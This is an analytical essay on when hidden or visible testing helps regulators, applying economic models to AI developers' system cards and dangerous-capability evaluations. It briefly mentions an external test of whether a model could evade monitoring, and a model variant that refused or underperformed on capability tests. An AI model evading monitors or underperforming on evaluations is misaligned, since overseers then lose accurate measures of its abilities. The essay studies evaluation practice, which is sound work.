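The loss comes from customers whom the most expensive phone suits best. Without the expert, the retailer can group them with the customers for cheaper phones, which makes a vague recommendation of a cheap phone persuasive enough to win over some people who shouldn't buy one. The expert would always sell the expensive phone to the customers it suits, because the retailer earns more on it. The remaining customers know this and require better evidence before they buy, so such a retailer does better to keep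 its sales staff uninformed.

When tests cost money, private knowledge can also raise firms' average earnings. In the example with a test costing 6.5, strong firms earn 2 and weak firms earn nothing, an average of 1. If no firm had private evidence, each would earn less than 0.2, because half of the testing budget would be spent on products with poor prospects. Degan and Li (2015), in *Persuasive signalling*, find something similar when more precise tests cost more. If outsiders are pessimistic enough initially, the firm prefers to learn about its product before choosing how precise a test to run.

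### Harder pass marks when silence is possible

So far outsiders have seen both the test and its result. DeMarzo and colleagues also consider a firm with private information in their model of silence, where buyers see the test only if the firm shows a result. In a separating equilibrium, a firm with poor private information follows the minimum principle and sets its pass mark at the price buyers pay when a firm is silent. A firm with good private information sets a higher pass mark, just high enough that the firm with poor information won't copy it.

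Suppose quality runs from 0 to 100 and the test gives no result 25% of the time. Half of the firms are strong, with an average quality of 67, and half are weak, with an average of 33. As quality goes from 0 to 100, its likelihood rises linearly for strong firms and falls linearly for weak ones, so every quality is equally common across all firms. The formulas in DeMarzo and colleagues' paper give a price of 35 for a firm that stays silent.

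| | Weak firm's own test | Strong firm's test |
|---|---|---|
| Pass mark | 35 | 54 |
| Price after a pass | 56 | 79 |
| Weak firm's chance of passing, if the test gives a result | 43% | 21% |
| Weak firm's average price, if the test gives a result | 44 | 44 |

The weak firm could get a much higher price by passing the harder test, but it would pass only half as often, so it gains nothing by switching. If the strong firm also used a mark of 35 and buyers could recognize its passes, they would pay 73 for them. The weak firm would then take the same test to get that price. The mark of 54 is therefore the lowest that lets buyers tell the two firms apart.

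### Copying the name of a test

A hard test can deter weak firms only if they have to take the same test to get the same credit. Outsiders may see a test's name and number of questions, but these are easy to copy. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, developers who report scores on the same benchmark don't necessarily run the same version of it. The scaffolding can also greatly affect the score when the model acts as an agent.

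How long a model can work is another such setting. In cyber tests, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that recent models can make good use of 10 to 50 times more tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. So if one developer stops its model early and another lets its model run longer, both can report the same named test, but the first model will look less dangerous.

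In the example with a test costing 6.5, suppose a weak firm can run a careless version under the same name that costs only 3 and passes 80% of unsafe products instead of half. If the regulator still believed that only strong firms took this test, the weak firm would pass 86% of the time and earn 5.6. The strong firm would also switch to the careless version, which would raise its earnings from 2 to 6.4. When both kinds of firm run it, a product that passes has only a 56% chance of being safe. A regulator that expects this rejects every product, just as it did when a firm could hide its effort.

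## When making tests visible leaves the regulator with less information

A regulator that watches a firm's testing can end up knowing less than if it had not watched. The regulator will want to watch if firms can run a careless test under a respectable name. But a firm usually decides whether to test and when to stop, and it may test less when someone is watching.

### Why a watched firm may prefer to learn nothing

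In Whitmeyer and Zhang's model, a firm can learn as much or as little as it likes about the quality of its product. It can then pay a fee for a certificate that states exactly what it found, or stay silent. Buyers, who stand in for the regulator here, pay a price equal to the quality they expect. They see only the certificate if testing is covert, but if it is overt they also see what the firm set out to learn, even when it shows no certificate.

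Suppose quality is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, learning is free and a certificate costs 0.1. Buyers pay 0.5 for an untested product. If they can see how the firm tests, they price its products correctly on average, so its average price is 0.5 whichever test it runs. Paying for certificates would only lower its profit, so the firm certifies nothing and buyers learn nothing.

A firm can't stick to this plan if buyers can't see whether it tested. If they assumed that it hadn't, they would pay 0.5 for a product without a certificate. The firm could then secretly test its product and buy a certificate whenever the quality was above 0.6. In those cases, which would occur 40% of the time, it would earn 0.7 on average after the fee, so its overall average earnings would rise from 0.5 to 0.58.

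Buyers expect this, so the price of an uncertified product keeps falling until it reaches 0.1, and the firm certifies every product with a quality above 0.2. A product worth exactly 0.2 brings in 0.1 after the fee, the same as it would without a certificate. Products below 0.2 are worth 0.1 on average, which is what buyers pay for them.

The firm certifies 80% of its products and earns 0.42 on average. It loses 0.08 to certification fees and would be better off if buyers could see that it hadn't tested.

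Buyers gain, though the model doesn't determine by how much. With overt testing, prices reflect none of the variation in quality. With hidden testing, they reflect 99% of it at best, when the certificates give exact qualities. At worst, the firm learns only whether a product is above or below 0.2, so buyers pay 0.6 for every certified product and prices reflect 48% of the variation.

The firm in DeMarzo and colleagues' model would likewise pay for a secret test but not for a visible one. Their minimum principle requires every test to cost the same, but Whitmeyer and Zhang get their result even when more precise tests cost more.

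### Cheap certificates and cheap tests

If learning costs anything, the firm pays only for a pass/fail test, because it can sell its certified products for the same average price whether or not it knows their exact quality. As the cost of learning shrinks towards zero, the outcome approaches the worst of the free-learning cases, in which prices reflect 48% of the variation in quality. If learning costs too much, the firm doesn't test even in secret. In Whitmeyer and Zhang's worked example, with a certification fee of 0.1, this happens once a perfect test would cost more than about 0.03.

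A free certificate is worse for buyers than one that costs a little. If certificates are free and learning isn't, the firm learns nothing. It gets a certificate confirming that its own estimate of quality is 0.5, because buyers would assume the worst about a firm without one.

To see why testing breaks down, suppose buyers paid 0.1 for any product the firm stayed silent about, because they thought the firm believed those products were worth 0.1. The firm could test those products slightly more, certify any that turned out to be a little better and stay silent about the rest. It would always want to do this, so the buyers' belief would always be wrong. A certification fee removes this incentive, because a small improvement no longer covers the price of a certificate.

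An official who subsidized certificates to encourage testing could therefore stop it. If the prior is uniform and learning costs very little, prices reflect the most variation, 75%, when the fee is 0.25.

All of this depends on buyers paying a fair price for an untested product, so that evidence gains the firm nothing on average. In the approval example, the regulator rejects an untested product, so the firm needs evidence and will test even when the regulator can see its tests. Whitmeyer and Zhang also leave open whether making tests visible would help where firms can hide or falsify evidence.

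### A firm that dislikes harm, but less than the regulator does

*Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2022) studies a firm that, unlike the firms discussed so far, cares whether its product is good, perhaps because of liability or its reputation. The product is already on the market, like an approved drug in further safety studies. At a deadline, the regulator decides whether to withdraw it.

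The firm and the regulator both want to keep a safe product and withdraw an unsafe one. They differ in their standards, meaning the lowest probability of safety at which each would keep the product. Suppose the prior probability of safety is 0.6 and the regulator's standard is 0.5, so the regulator would keep an untested product.

Testing is free, and at any moment it may produce conclusive proof that the product is safe or that it is unsafe. Proof arrives at an average rate of 2 per unit of time if the product is safe and 1 if it is unsafe. The deadline is at time 1. Because proof comes faster for safe products, the odds that the product is safe fall as time passes without proof, from 1.5 at the start to 1.5 × e<sup>−t</sup> at time t.

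The table follows 1,000 products.

| | At the start | Still without proof at time 0.41 | Still without proof at the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe products | 600 | 267 | 81 |
| Unsafe products | 400 | 267 | 147 |
| Probability of safety | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

Suppose a firm has a standard of 0.2, meaning that it minds losing a safe product four times as much as keeping an unsafe one. The regulator is watching the tests, and the firm has found no proof by time 0.41. If the firm stops now, the regulator is just willing to keep the product. If the firm tests until the deadline and still finds no proof, the regulator will withdraw it.

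Of the products still without proof at that point, continuing to test would remove all 267 unsafe ones but also lose 81 safe ones. This firm values removing 267 unsafe products only as much as keeping 67 safe ones. So it stops, and the regulator never learns what testing for the remaining time would have shown.

Now suppose the testing is hidden. The firm tests until the deadline and reports to the regulator only if it finds proof of danger, which it does for 253 of the 400 unsafe products. It says nothing about the other 747 products, of which 600 are safe. The regulator therefore puts the probability that each of these products is safe at 0.80 and keeps all 747.

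When the regulator can see the tests, only 133 unsafe products are withdrawn. Hiding the tests removes another 120 unsafe products and no safe ones, so both sides are better off. Silence was bad news in every earlier model, but here it raises the regulator's belief that the product is safe from 0.6 to 0.8, because this firm would have spoken up if it had known the product was dangerous.

### How large the disagreement has to be

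A firm with a standard of 0.3 behaves differently when the regulator can see its tests. It tests until the deadline, even though it loses 81 safe products, because removing 267 unsafe products is worth as much to it as keeping 114 safe ones. The regulator sees every test and decides correctly on 919 of the 1,000 products. Its only mistakes are the 81 safe products it withdraws for lack of proof.

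If this firm can test in secret, it says nothing about the 228 products without proof, and the regulator keeps them. Most of them are unsafe, so the regulator is now right about only 853 products. Secrecy produces no extra testing here, so the regulator only loses information.

A firm whose standard is below about 0.23 tests more when its tests are hidden. A firm slightly above that conceals more but doesn't test more. Above 0.36, the firm agrees with the regulator that products without proof should be dropped, and secrecy changes nothing. So the regulator benefits from secrecy only when the firm's standard is below about 0.23, where their views are furthest apart.

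This happens only if the firm dislikes harm enough to act on proof of danger. Herresthal points out that a firm with no concern about harm wouldn't run tests, visible or hidden, since the regulator would leave its untested product on the market and evidence could only get it withdrawn.

The regulator's standard matters too. If it were between 0.6 and 0.8, the regulator would withdraw an untested product, so a watched firm would have nothing to lose by testing until the deadline, and secrecy would only hurt the regulator. If it were above 0.8, the regulator wouldn't accept silence, and the firm would have to show its evidence anyway.

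### Whether the regulator could count on this

The benefit of secrecy depends on which equilibrium is played. Hidden testing has a second equilibrium, in which the regulator withdraws any product that the firm is silent about. The firm then has to show its results to keep the product on the market, and it stops testing at time 0.41, as it would if the tests were visible.

The good equilibrium also depends on firms withholding proof of safety. The silent group of 747 products includes 519 that firms have proved safe. If firms showed that proof, the silent group would shrink to the 228 products without it, and the regulator would withdraw them. In the model, a firm with proof has no reason to show it, because it expects the regulator to keep the product regardless. But Herresthal notes that a firm unsure of the regulator's standard would show its proof as a precaution. Most real companies with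 conclusive evidence of safety would surely publish it.

The regulator could avoid the problem by leaving the decision to the firm. Herresthal shows that this gives the same result as the good equilibrium, because in that equilibrium the regulator only follows the firm's recommendation. Leaving the decision to the firm is more robust but hard to defend in public, since the regulator would have to say that it trusts the firms it disagrees with most.

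Herresthal's result doesn't require conclusive proof. When evidence builds up gradually and little time is left for further tests to change the firm's own mind, a firm whose tests are visible stops testing once the regulator is just willing to keep the product. Hiding the tests can then help even a regulator that would have withdrawn an untested product.

### Watching some of the time

A regulator can do better with partial visibility than with either full secrecy or full visibility. Suppose at the deadline it sees the firm's complete results with a probability both sides know in advance, and otherwise sees only what the firm chooses to show. For the firm with a standard of 0.2, Herresthal's formula gives a best probability of 67%. The firm then still tests until the deadline, and the regulator decides correctly on 897 products, compared with 853 under full secrecy and 733 under full visibility.

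At 67%, the firm is indifferent between stopping at time 0.41 and continuing to test. If the regulator looked any more often, the firm would stop early and the number of right decisions would drop to 733. Looking too rarely does much less harm, because each percentage point below 67% reduces right decisions by less than one in 1,000. A regulator that had to guess the firm's standard should therefore err toward looking less often.

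The best probability falls as the disagreement grows. For a firm with a standard of 0.1, it is only about 20%, and the regulator judges 866 products correctly. This works only if the same good equilibrium holds.

### Hiding one part of a study

A regulator may see some features of a test and not others. *False Positives and Transparency* (Libgober 2022) shows that outsiders can gain from not seeing a feature, even when that feature lets the firm bias the result.

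Suppose a claim, such as that a drug works, has a 1/4 chance of being true. Outsiders put effort into following it up in proportion to how likely they think it is to be true. The firm profits from that effort if the claim is true. Its expected payoff before costs is the average of the square of outsiders' posterior, and outsiders' benefit rises with that average. With no study, the average would be 0.063.

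The firm can run a plain study or a rigorous one, and it can bias the plain one at no cost. The figures come from an example in Libgober's *Online Appendix for "False Positives and Transparency"*.

| Study | True claims it confirms | False claims it confirms | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 40% | None | 0.125 |
| Plain, with bias | 50% | 17% | 0.083 |
| Rigorous | 75% | None | 0.192 |

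Suppose the rigorous study costs 0.09 more than the plain one. If outsiders can see everything, the firm gets 0.125 from an unbiased plain study and 0.102 from the rigorous one, so it runs the plain study.

If outsiders can't see whether the firm has biased a plain study, they won't trust it. If they did, the firm would bias it, because that confirms more of the true claims. The plain study is therefore now worth only 0.083 to the firm. The rigorous study is harder to bias and is still worth 0.102 after its cost, so the firm switches to it, and the value of the information to outsiders rises from 0.125 to 0.192.

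This works only if the rigorous study costs between 0.067 and 0.109. Below that range, the firm would run it in either case, and above it, the firm would choose the biased study.

The result reverses if the rigorous study is the easier one to bias. In a second example from the same appendix, bias makes the rigorous study confirm 88% of true claims but also 67% of false ones, which lowers the study's value to 0.070. If the rigorous study costs less than 0.067 and outsiders can see everything, the firm runs it without bias. If they can't see the bias, the firm runs the biased plain study instead, and the value of the information falls from 0.192 to 0.083. So a regulator that hides one feature of a study, or allows it to stay hidden, is relying on firms to compensate with a visible feature that makes the hidden bias less of a worry.

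### When refusing untested products isn't enough

Several of these results arise because outsiders accept an untested product. But a regulator that rejects untested products can also lose by seeing how the firm tests, because the firm can then choose a lax test and have the regulator believe the result.

*Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (Lou, 2023) gives an example with three outcomes, which we again call rejection, a limited release and a full release. They are worth 0, 1 and 1.2 to the firm. One product in five is good. The regulator allows a limited release once the probability that a product is good reaches 2/5, and a full release at 4/5.

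With public testing, the firm uses a lax test that passes every good product and 3/8 of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 products, 200 good and 300 bad ones get a limited release. With private testing, the firm can hide later tests but not earlier ones. As in Dai and colleagues' example, it would be tempted to run one more test after a product passes the lax one, so the regulator stops accepting a pass on the lax test alone. The firm's best response is a single test that passes every good product but only 1/16 of the bad ones. Now 200 good and 50 bad products get a full release. The firm's average payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.3, and the regulator learns much more than with public testing.

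### Watching a test and requiring one

In all of these models, the firm chooses how much to test. A regulator could avoid most of these problems by requiring a particular test and watching the firm carry it out. If the firm in Whitmeyer and Zhang's model had to learn and publish the exact quality of every product, prices would reflect all of the variation in quality. If the firm in Herresthal's model had to test until the deadline and show every result, the regulator would be right about 919 products, whatever the firm's standard.

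The requirement is hard to enforce. With a prior of 0.6 and a standard of 0.5, the regulator would rather keep an untested product than withdraw it, so a firm that ignores the rule can expect its product to stay on the market unless the law forces the regulator to withdraw it. Drug regulators face this problem. Herresthal cites evidence that companies often don't carry out the studies regulators request after approval, and quotes a campaigner who said that the American regulator's only sanction was to take the drug off the market, which would often be bad for public health.

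A regulator can enforce a requirement more easily before approval, because it can keep the product off the market until the firm complies. But the regulator still has to see enough of the test to know that the firm did it properly. In the effort example, if the rule required only that the firm run a test, the firm would run the weak one.

A duty to publish results can discourage testing even when nobody can see whether a firm has tested. In DeMarzo and colleagues' two-test example, the firm was willing to pay for the more reliable test because buyers suspected silent firms of hiding bad results. If the law makes the firm publish every result it gets, buyers know that a silent firm has no results, and they pay it 0.5. The firm's average price is then 0.5 with or without the test, so it won't spend anything on testing.

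Economists have known about this effect since the 1980s. Herresthal also describes a 2018 finding by Dahm and colleagues that imperfect enforcement of disclosure rules may be best, because stricter monitoring can lead some firms to stop running trials.

A regulator may be able to design its testing requirement so that a firm reveals what it knows. *When to Request Evidence?* (2026) studies a decision-maker who can require tests in two periods while the other side also gathers evidence privately. Under certain conditions, the decision-maker can get full disclosure by committing to a rule that makes the second test depend on whether the first report was good news, bad news or missing. Escudé showed that a certifier that confirms only conclusive proof can have a similar effect when a firm needs a certificate to win approval.

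The standard for passing a required test also affects who takes it. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022) points out that a looser standard of evidence encourages companies to run trials of less promising drugs. Suppose approval is worth 1,000 to a company and a trial costs 40. If useless drugs pass 5% of the time, a company that knows its drug is useless gains 10 on average by running the trial. If they pass only 1% of the time, the company would lose 30 on average, so it doesn't run the trial.

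### What drug companies did when they had to publish more

Two American disclosure rules show how companies respond in practice, though for reasons these models leave out. A law passed in 2007 made drug companies publish the designs and results of their trials, including failures. Hsu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation*, found that companies became about 5% more likely to suspend a project and started fewer new ones. The changes were larger for diseases where companies, rather than universities, sponsored most of the trials and the law therefore revealed more. Serious adverse events among patients also fell more for companies working on those diseases.

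A rule that took effect in 2017 tightened the reporting requirements. Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues found in *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development* that the share of unsuccessful mid-stage trials with published results rose from 60% to 75%. But the median length of these trials rose from about 700 days to about 900, and the share of early-stage trials that companies followed up with another trial within a year fell from nearly 70% to less than half.

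In both cases the researchers attribute much of the change to companies learning from their rivals. A company that sees a similar drug fail may drop its own, and one that expects a rival to publish soon may wait. Cunningham and colleagues found that after the 2017 rule, but not before, companies were less likely to start a trial when many related trials had finished but not yet reported. Simple comparisons of trial lengths before and after the rule could reflect other changes, and evidence on whether the rule reduced the number of new trials is mixed.

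This mechanism differs from the one in Whitmeyer and Zhang and in Herresthal, where a firm avoids tests because outsiders would see bad news about its own product. It also isn't clearly a loss. Dropping a drug because a similar one has failed can spare patients a pointless trial, and none of the models above has a second firm that could benefit from the first one's results.

### When visibility helps

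The table compares hidden and visible testing in the worked examples. "Right decisions" are out of 1,000 products, and the results for hidden testing assume the good equilibrium in Herresthal's model.

| Situation | Hidden testing | Visible testing | Effect of visibility on the regulator or buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers pay a fair price for untested products, and a certificate costs 0.1 | Firm certifies 80% of products | Firm certifies nothing | Hurts |
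| Regulator keeps untested products, and the firm's standard is 0.2 | 853 right decisions | 733 | Hurts |
| Same firm, but the law makes it test until the deadline | 853 | 919 | Helps |
| Regulator keeps untested products, and the firm's standard is 0.3 | 853 | 919 | Helps |
| Regulator keeps untested products, and the firm's standard is 0.4 | 919 | 919 | None |
| Regulator keeps untested products, and the firm doesn't care about harm | 600, with no testing | 600, with no testing | None |
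| Regulator refuses untested products, and the firm can hide weak effort (effort example) | No approvals | Approval for 82% of models after a thorough test | Helps |
| Regulator refuses untested products, and the firm can add private tests (Lou's example) | 1 in 16 bad products passes | 3 in 8 bad products pass | Hurts |
| Firm can bias a plain study but not a rigorous one, which costs 0.09 more | Rigorous study | Plain study without bias | Hurts |
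| Firm can bias both studies, and the rigorous one costs less than 0.067 more | Plain study with bias | Rigorous study without bias | Helps |

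## What AI developers' reports let outsiders infer about testing effort

When an AI developer releases a major model, it usually publishes a report, called a system card or model card, on the tests it ran beforehand. Some of these reports are more than 200 pages long. In the effort example, where one model in five is dangerous, a model with a clean report still had a 2.4% chance of being dangerous if the test was thorough and a 14.9% chance if it was weak. Someone reading a real card therefore has to judge how thorough the testing was.

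### What the cards include and leave out

The Virology Capabilities Test measures how well a model solves problems that arise in laboratory work with viruses. OpenAI and Anthropic both published results from it in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the number of questions (322), the marking rule and the scores of 36 virologists. The virologists averaged 22%, and Astra scored 56%. OpenAI treats a score of 31%, roughly the cutoff for the top fifth of experts, as a sign of high capability.

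Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model, with stricter safeguards in the Fable version. Mythos 5.1 scored 58%. Anthropic counts any score of at least 22% as notable, so the two companies set different thresholds for the same test.

Scores also depend on how the developer counts refusals. Astra's training leads it to refuse some questions about dangerous biology, which lowers its score but not its ability. OpenAI therefore publishes a second score that counts every refusal as a correct answer. This raises Astra's score from 56% to 63% on the virology test, and from 63% to 90% on a 60-question test of the practical know-how needed to create a biological threat, where OpenAI's threshold is 80%. An outsider who saw only the 63% on the second test would think Astra was well below the threshold.

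Anthropic's solution is to test a "helpful-only" version of the model, without the safeguards. A reader has to look closely to find out where it did so, because Anthropic states in a summary in the card that the evaluations used the final version of Mythos 5.1, but explains later that several of the biology scores came from an earlier helpful-only version. Even that version occasionally refused or underperformed, though Anthropic doesn't think this affected its conclusions.

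Such disclosures are an improvement on early 2025, when the research group FAR.AI published *Mind the Mitigation Gap*. The paper found that most developers reported tests either with safeguards or without them, but not both, and credited only OpenAI's o1 report with covering both in detail. But a developer can still test one form of a model and release another. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), customers may get Grok 4.20 either as a single agent or as several agents working together, and xAI tested the single agent unless it states otherwise.

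The cards disclose much less about elicitation. OpenAI introduces its tests of dangerous capabilities by saying it tried "a variety of elicitation methods, including scaffolding and prompting where relevant". Readers can't tell from this how many prompts the testers tried. Some developers name the tools they gave the model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a table comparing developers, lists Bash and Python as an example of what one developer disclosed about its cyber tests. Outsiders can learn from this which tools the model could use, but not how long anyone spent getting it to use them well.

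The number of attempts can matter as much as the tools. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. According to OpenAI's figures, relayed in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks at the first attempt and 99.2% within four, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 55.9% and 68.7%. Outsiders couldn't have calculated the four-attempt rates from the first-attempt rates. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, GPT-5.6 Sol would have solved 96% of the tasks within four attempts. It solved far fewer because it kept failing the same tasks.

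Developers report staff time mainly for exercises that involve people. In one Anthropic exercise, five biologists working with AI specialists had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. The results of such exercises depend on who takes part. When Anthropic asked three chemistry experts to rate how much Mythos 5.1 would help someone trying to cause a catastrophe, two compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a score of zero.

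Neither company reports how many hours its staff spent on the virology test or how many runs it discarded. Anthropic does disclose that it rewrote its version of the test to support newer models' settings, and it reports scores from both versions. Claude Opus 5 fell from 59% on the old version to 55% on the new one, while Claude Mythos 5 rose from 56% to 59%. Anthropic considers these differences unimportant, and they are small compared with the gap between either model and the experts. But a developer that reported only one version could have chosen which model looked more capable, much as some developers did with their private entries on Chatbot Arena.

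Outsiders often find it hardest to learn what result would have changed the developer's decision. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 falls short of its second biology threshold, which a model reaches if it can stand in for one of the world's few leading specialists. It based this on weaknesses such as poor strategic judgement and a lack of original ideas. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the card for the next version and agreed that it hadn't reached the threshold either, but he wanted to know what higher score would have counted as reaching it.

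The safety policy that Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, a summary of an earlier Anthropic card. Google DeepMind still defines thresholds. Its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes a "Critical Capability Level" as the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a particular route. Google also uses an alert threshold, which a model reaches before the critical level. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an archive entry on a 2026 card, records that Gemini 3.1 Pro has reached the alert threshold for cyber capabilities but not the critical level. Having two thresholds at least lets readers see that a model is getting closer to the critical level.

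### How three reports from 2025 measured up

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) uses STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues had proposed, to check how much developers disclose. It covers three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed reports at the time, so other developers would probably have done worse.

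Three researchers scored each chemical or biological benchmark in a report on up to 23 items, deciding whether the developer had met, partly met or not met each one. Usually, two of them scored a benchmark separately before all three settled on a result. The companies could comment before the scores became final.

Eight items were fully met at least once, and another eight were only partly met. No report met the remaining seven, which included a sample question, a full account of elicitation, and a statement of what evidence would have led the developer to a different conclusion. On their best-documented benchmarks, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable items, Anthropic 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind 5 of 19.

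Some of the omissions changed what a reader would conclude. OpenAI gave o3 and its predecessor o1 an easy form of the virology test, in which the model picks one correct answer. Both scored 59%, so o3 looked no more capable than o1. When SecureBio, which developed the test, asked for every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three.

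These findings cover three reports, one area of danger and one type of test. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were getting more detailed, and the virology test supports this. In 2026, OpenAI used the harder form of the test and published a threshold based on experts' scores. OpenAI has changed much less on elicitation. In its o3 report, it warned that its evaluations "represent a lower bound for potential capabilities", and the warning in the Astra card differs by one word.

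### What happened when someone tested again

A checklist measures how much a developer discloses about its testing. Someone else has to test the same model again to find out how much of its ability the first testers missed, and the differences between the two sets of results have sometimes been very large.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a case involving CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tests from Meta. In the original results, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the vulnerabilities of one common type. A separate team, Project Naptime, then gave the model better scaffolding, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times.

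Similar gaps appeared in 2025. Anthropic tested two versions of Claude Sonnet on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. The newer version scored 0.24 and the older one 0.21, but METR had already got 0.51 from the older version on the same tasks. Anthropic noted that the scores weren't directly comparable. Still, the difference between METR's and Anthropic's scores for the older version was ten times the difference between Anthropic's scores for the two versions. Google DeepMind's own testing produced a similar gap. It first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then allowed the model several attempts and revised the score to about 0.72.

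These cases show how far off a reported score can be, but not how far off scores usually are, because large gaps attract more attention than small ones. A large gap also doesn't prove that the model was dangerous. Few people would argue that GPT-4 Turbo was a serious hacking threat, but it was still a mistake to treat its score of 5% as evidence that it couldn't exploit these vulnerabilities.

The gap is harder to measure for 2026 models because the outside tests that developers describe often measure something different from the developers' own tests. For example, UK AISI examined whether Astra could evade monitoring, not how well it would do on OpenAI's biology tests with better elicitation. UK AISI also had limited time and couldn't complete the tests in which Astra works as an agent.

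METR has come closest to checking a developer's conclusion. One of Anthropic's two reasons for concluding that Mythos 5.1 hadn't crossed its threshold for automated research was that it hadn't seen AI cause a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's progress. METR's outside testing of Mythos 5.1 was consistent with Anthropic's assessment. But according to Mowshowitz, METR estimated in November 2026 that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz therefore disputes Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 hasn't crossed the threshold either. METR's estimate is inconclusive because its central figure is just under 2, but outsiders could compare it with Anthropic's criterion only because Anthropic had published a number.

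Outside testers have less opportunity to check than they used to. Some told Axios in July 2026 that they now get days with a model before its release instead of weeks. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that they often share one connection with a usage cap, so they can't run large tests in time. After release, anyone can test the public version, but the version that matters may be restricted. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that everyone can use Fable, while organizations must apply for access to Mythos. Rerunning the biology tests on Fable mostly measures its safeguards.

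### Why developers hold back detail

Reed and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gaps they found, besides the fear of helping attackers. Elicitation methods may be commercially valuable. Published questions can end up in the training data of later models, which would then score well by reproducing memorized answers. Developers may not want to name a decisive result in advance because the science of testing is young and they prefer to weigh all the evidence together. Some may not have thought to include the information.

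Each of these problems has a partial solution. A developer can show its elicitation methods to an independent body, as McCaslin and colleagues proposed. It can also publish one sample question with the pathogen's name removed, and describe the kind of result that would worry it without making a binding commitment.

The reasons also don't explain everything the reports leave out. The wording of a successful prompt could help an attacker, but it wouldn't help them to know how many hours testers spent looking for it, how many set-ups they tried, how many attempts the model got at each question or how many runs they threw away. Developers could publish most of what outsiders need to judge effort without revealing how to get dangerous answers. A rival might learn something from the hours and the computing budget, but probably not much.

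Samadi (2026) observes in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* that system cards are now part of how developers publicly account for their models, even when the evidence that matters most to a decision is not public.

### What a clean report is worth, with and without a rerun

Suppose an outsider thinks the developer in the effort example is equally likely to have run the thorough test or the weak one. Out of 200 models, half tested each way, 82 + 94 = 176 get a clean report, and 2 + 14 = 16 of those are dangerous. A model with a clean report therefore has a 9.1% chance of being dangerous.

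This is a little above the midpoint between 2.4% and 14.9% because weak tests produce more clean reports than thorough tests do. A clean report therefore lowers the probability that the test was thorough from 50% to 47%.

The regulator in the example accepts a risk of up to 10%, so it would be just willing to approve if it had some reason to think that half of developers are conscientious.

Now suppose an independent group tests the same model and also finds nothing. The table shows the chance that the model is dangerous given both results. The third and fourth columns assume that each group's chance of missing a danger doesn't depend on whether the other missed it.

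| What outsiders believe about the developer's test | Clean report only | Clean weak rerun | Clean thorough rerun | Clean thorough rerun with shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 2.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% | 2.4% |
| Either, equally likely | 9.1% | 6.5% | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| Weak | 14.9% | 10.9% | 1.7% | 2.4% |

After a thorough rerun, outsiders hardly need to know how hard the developer looked, because the risk is below 2% in every case. A weak rerun helps much less, and if the developer's test was also weak, the risk is still above the regulator's limit. So outsiders also need to know how much effort went into the rerun, which may be weak if testers have only a few days and a cap on use.

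The last column assumes, more pessimistically, that the rerun catches everything the weak test would have caught but misses exactly the dangers that the developer's thorough test would have missed. This could happen if both groups use the same questions and scaffolding. The risk then falls no lower than 2.4%. A rerun is therefore most useful when the second group develops its own way of drawing out the model's abilities, as Project Naptime did.

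A rerun can also find a danger that the developer missed. A thorough rerun would do this for about 13 of the 94 models with a clean report from a weak test, but for only about 2 of the 82 with a clean report from a thorough one. The ratio is 7 to 1, so after such a finding, an outsider who had thought the two tests equally likely should be 87.5% sure that the developer's test was weak. If the developer tests its next model the same way and reports nothing, the finding raises the chance of danger from 9.1% to 13.5%, which takes it over the regulator's limit.

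Outsiders learn a lot about the model from a clean rerun, but the result barely changes the developer's reputation. The probability that the developer tested thoroughly stays at about 50%, because most models are harmless and would have passed any test.

### Which inferences hold

A high score on a dangerous-capability test is informative even when outsiders know little about the testers. If a model exploited 71% of the vulnerabilities, it can exploit at least that many, and more effort could only have raised the figure, so the score is a lower bound on the model's ability at the test. But real tasks may differ from the test, the model may have seen the questions in training, and marking can be too generous. Anthropic warns that in its test of whether a model can get dangerous DNA past screening systems, the automatic marking may pass some designs that wouldn't produce a working virus.

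A report of danger is evidence that the developer tested thoroughly. In the effort example, the thorough test finds danger in 18 out of 100 models and the weak test in 6. If an outsider initially thought the two tests equally likely, a report of danger raises the probability that the test was thorough from 50% to 75%. OpenAI announced that Astra had reached "Critical", the level of cyber capability at which its policy requires safeguards even for use inside the company. Readers can believe this without knowing how OpenAI elicited the capability, and the announcement is some evidence that OpenAI tested thoroughly.

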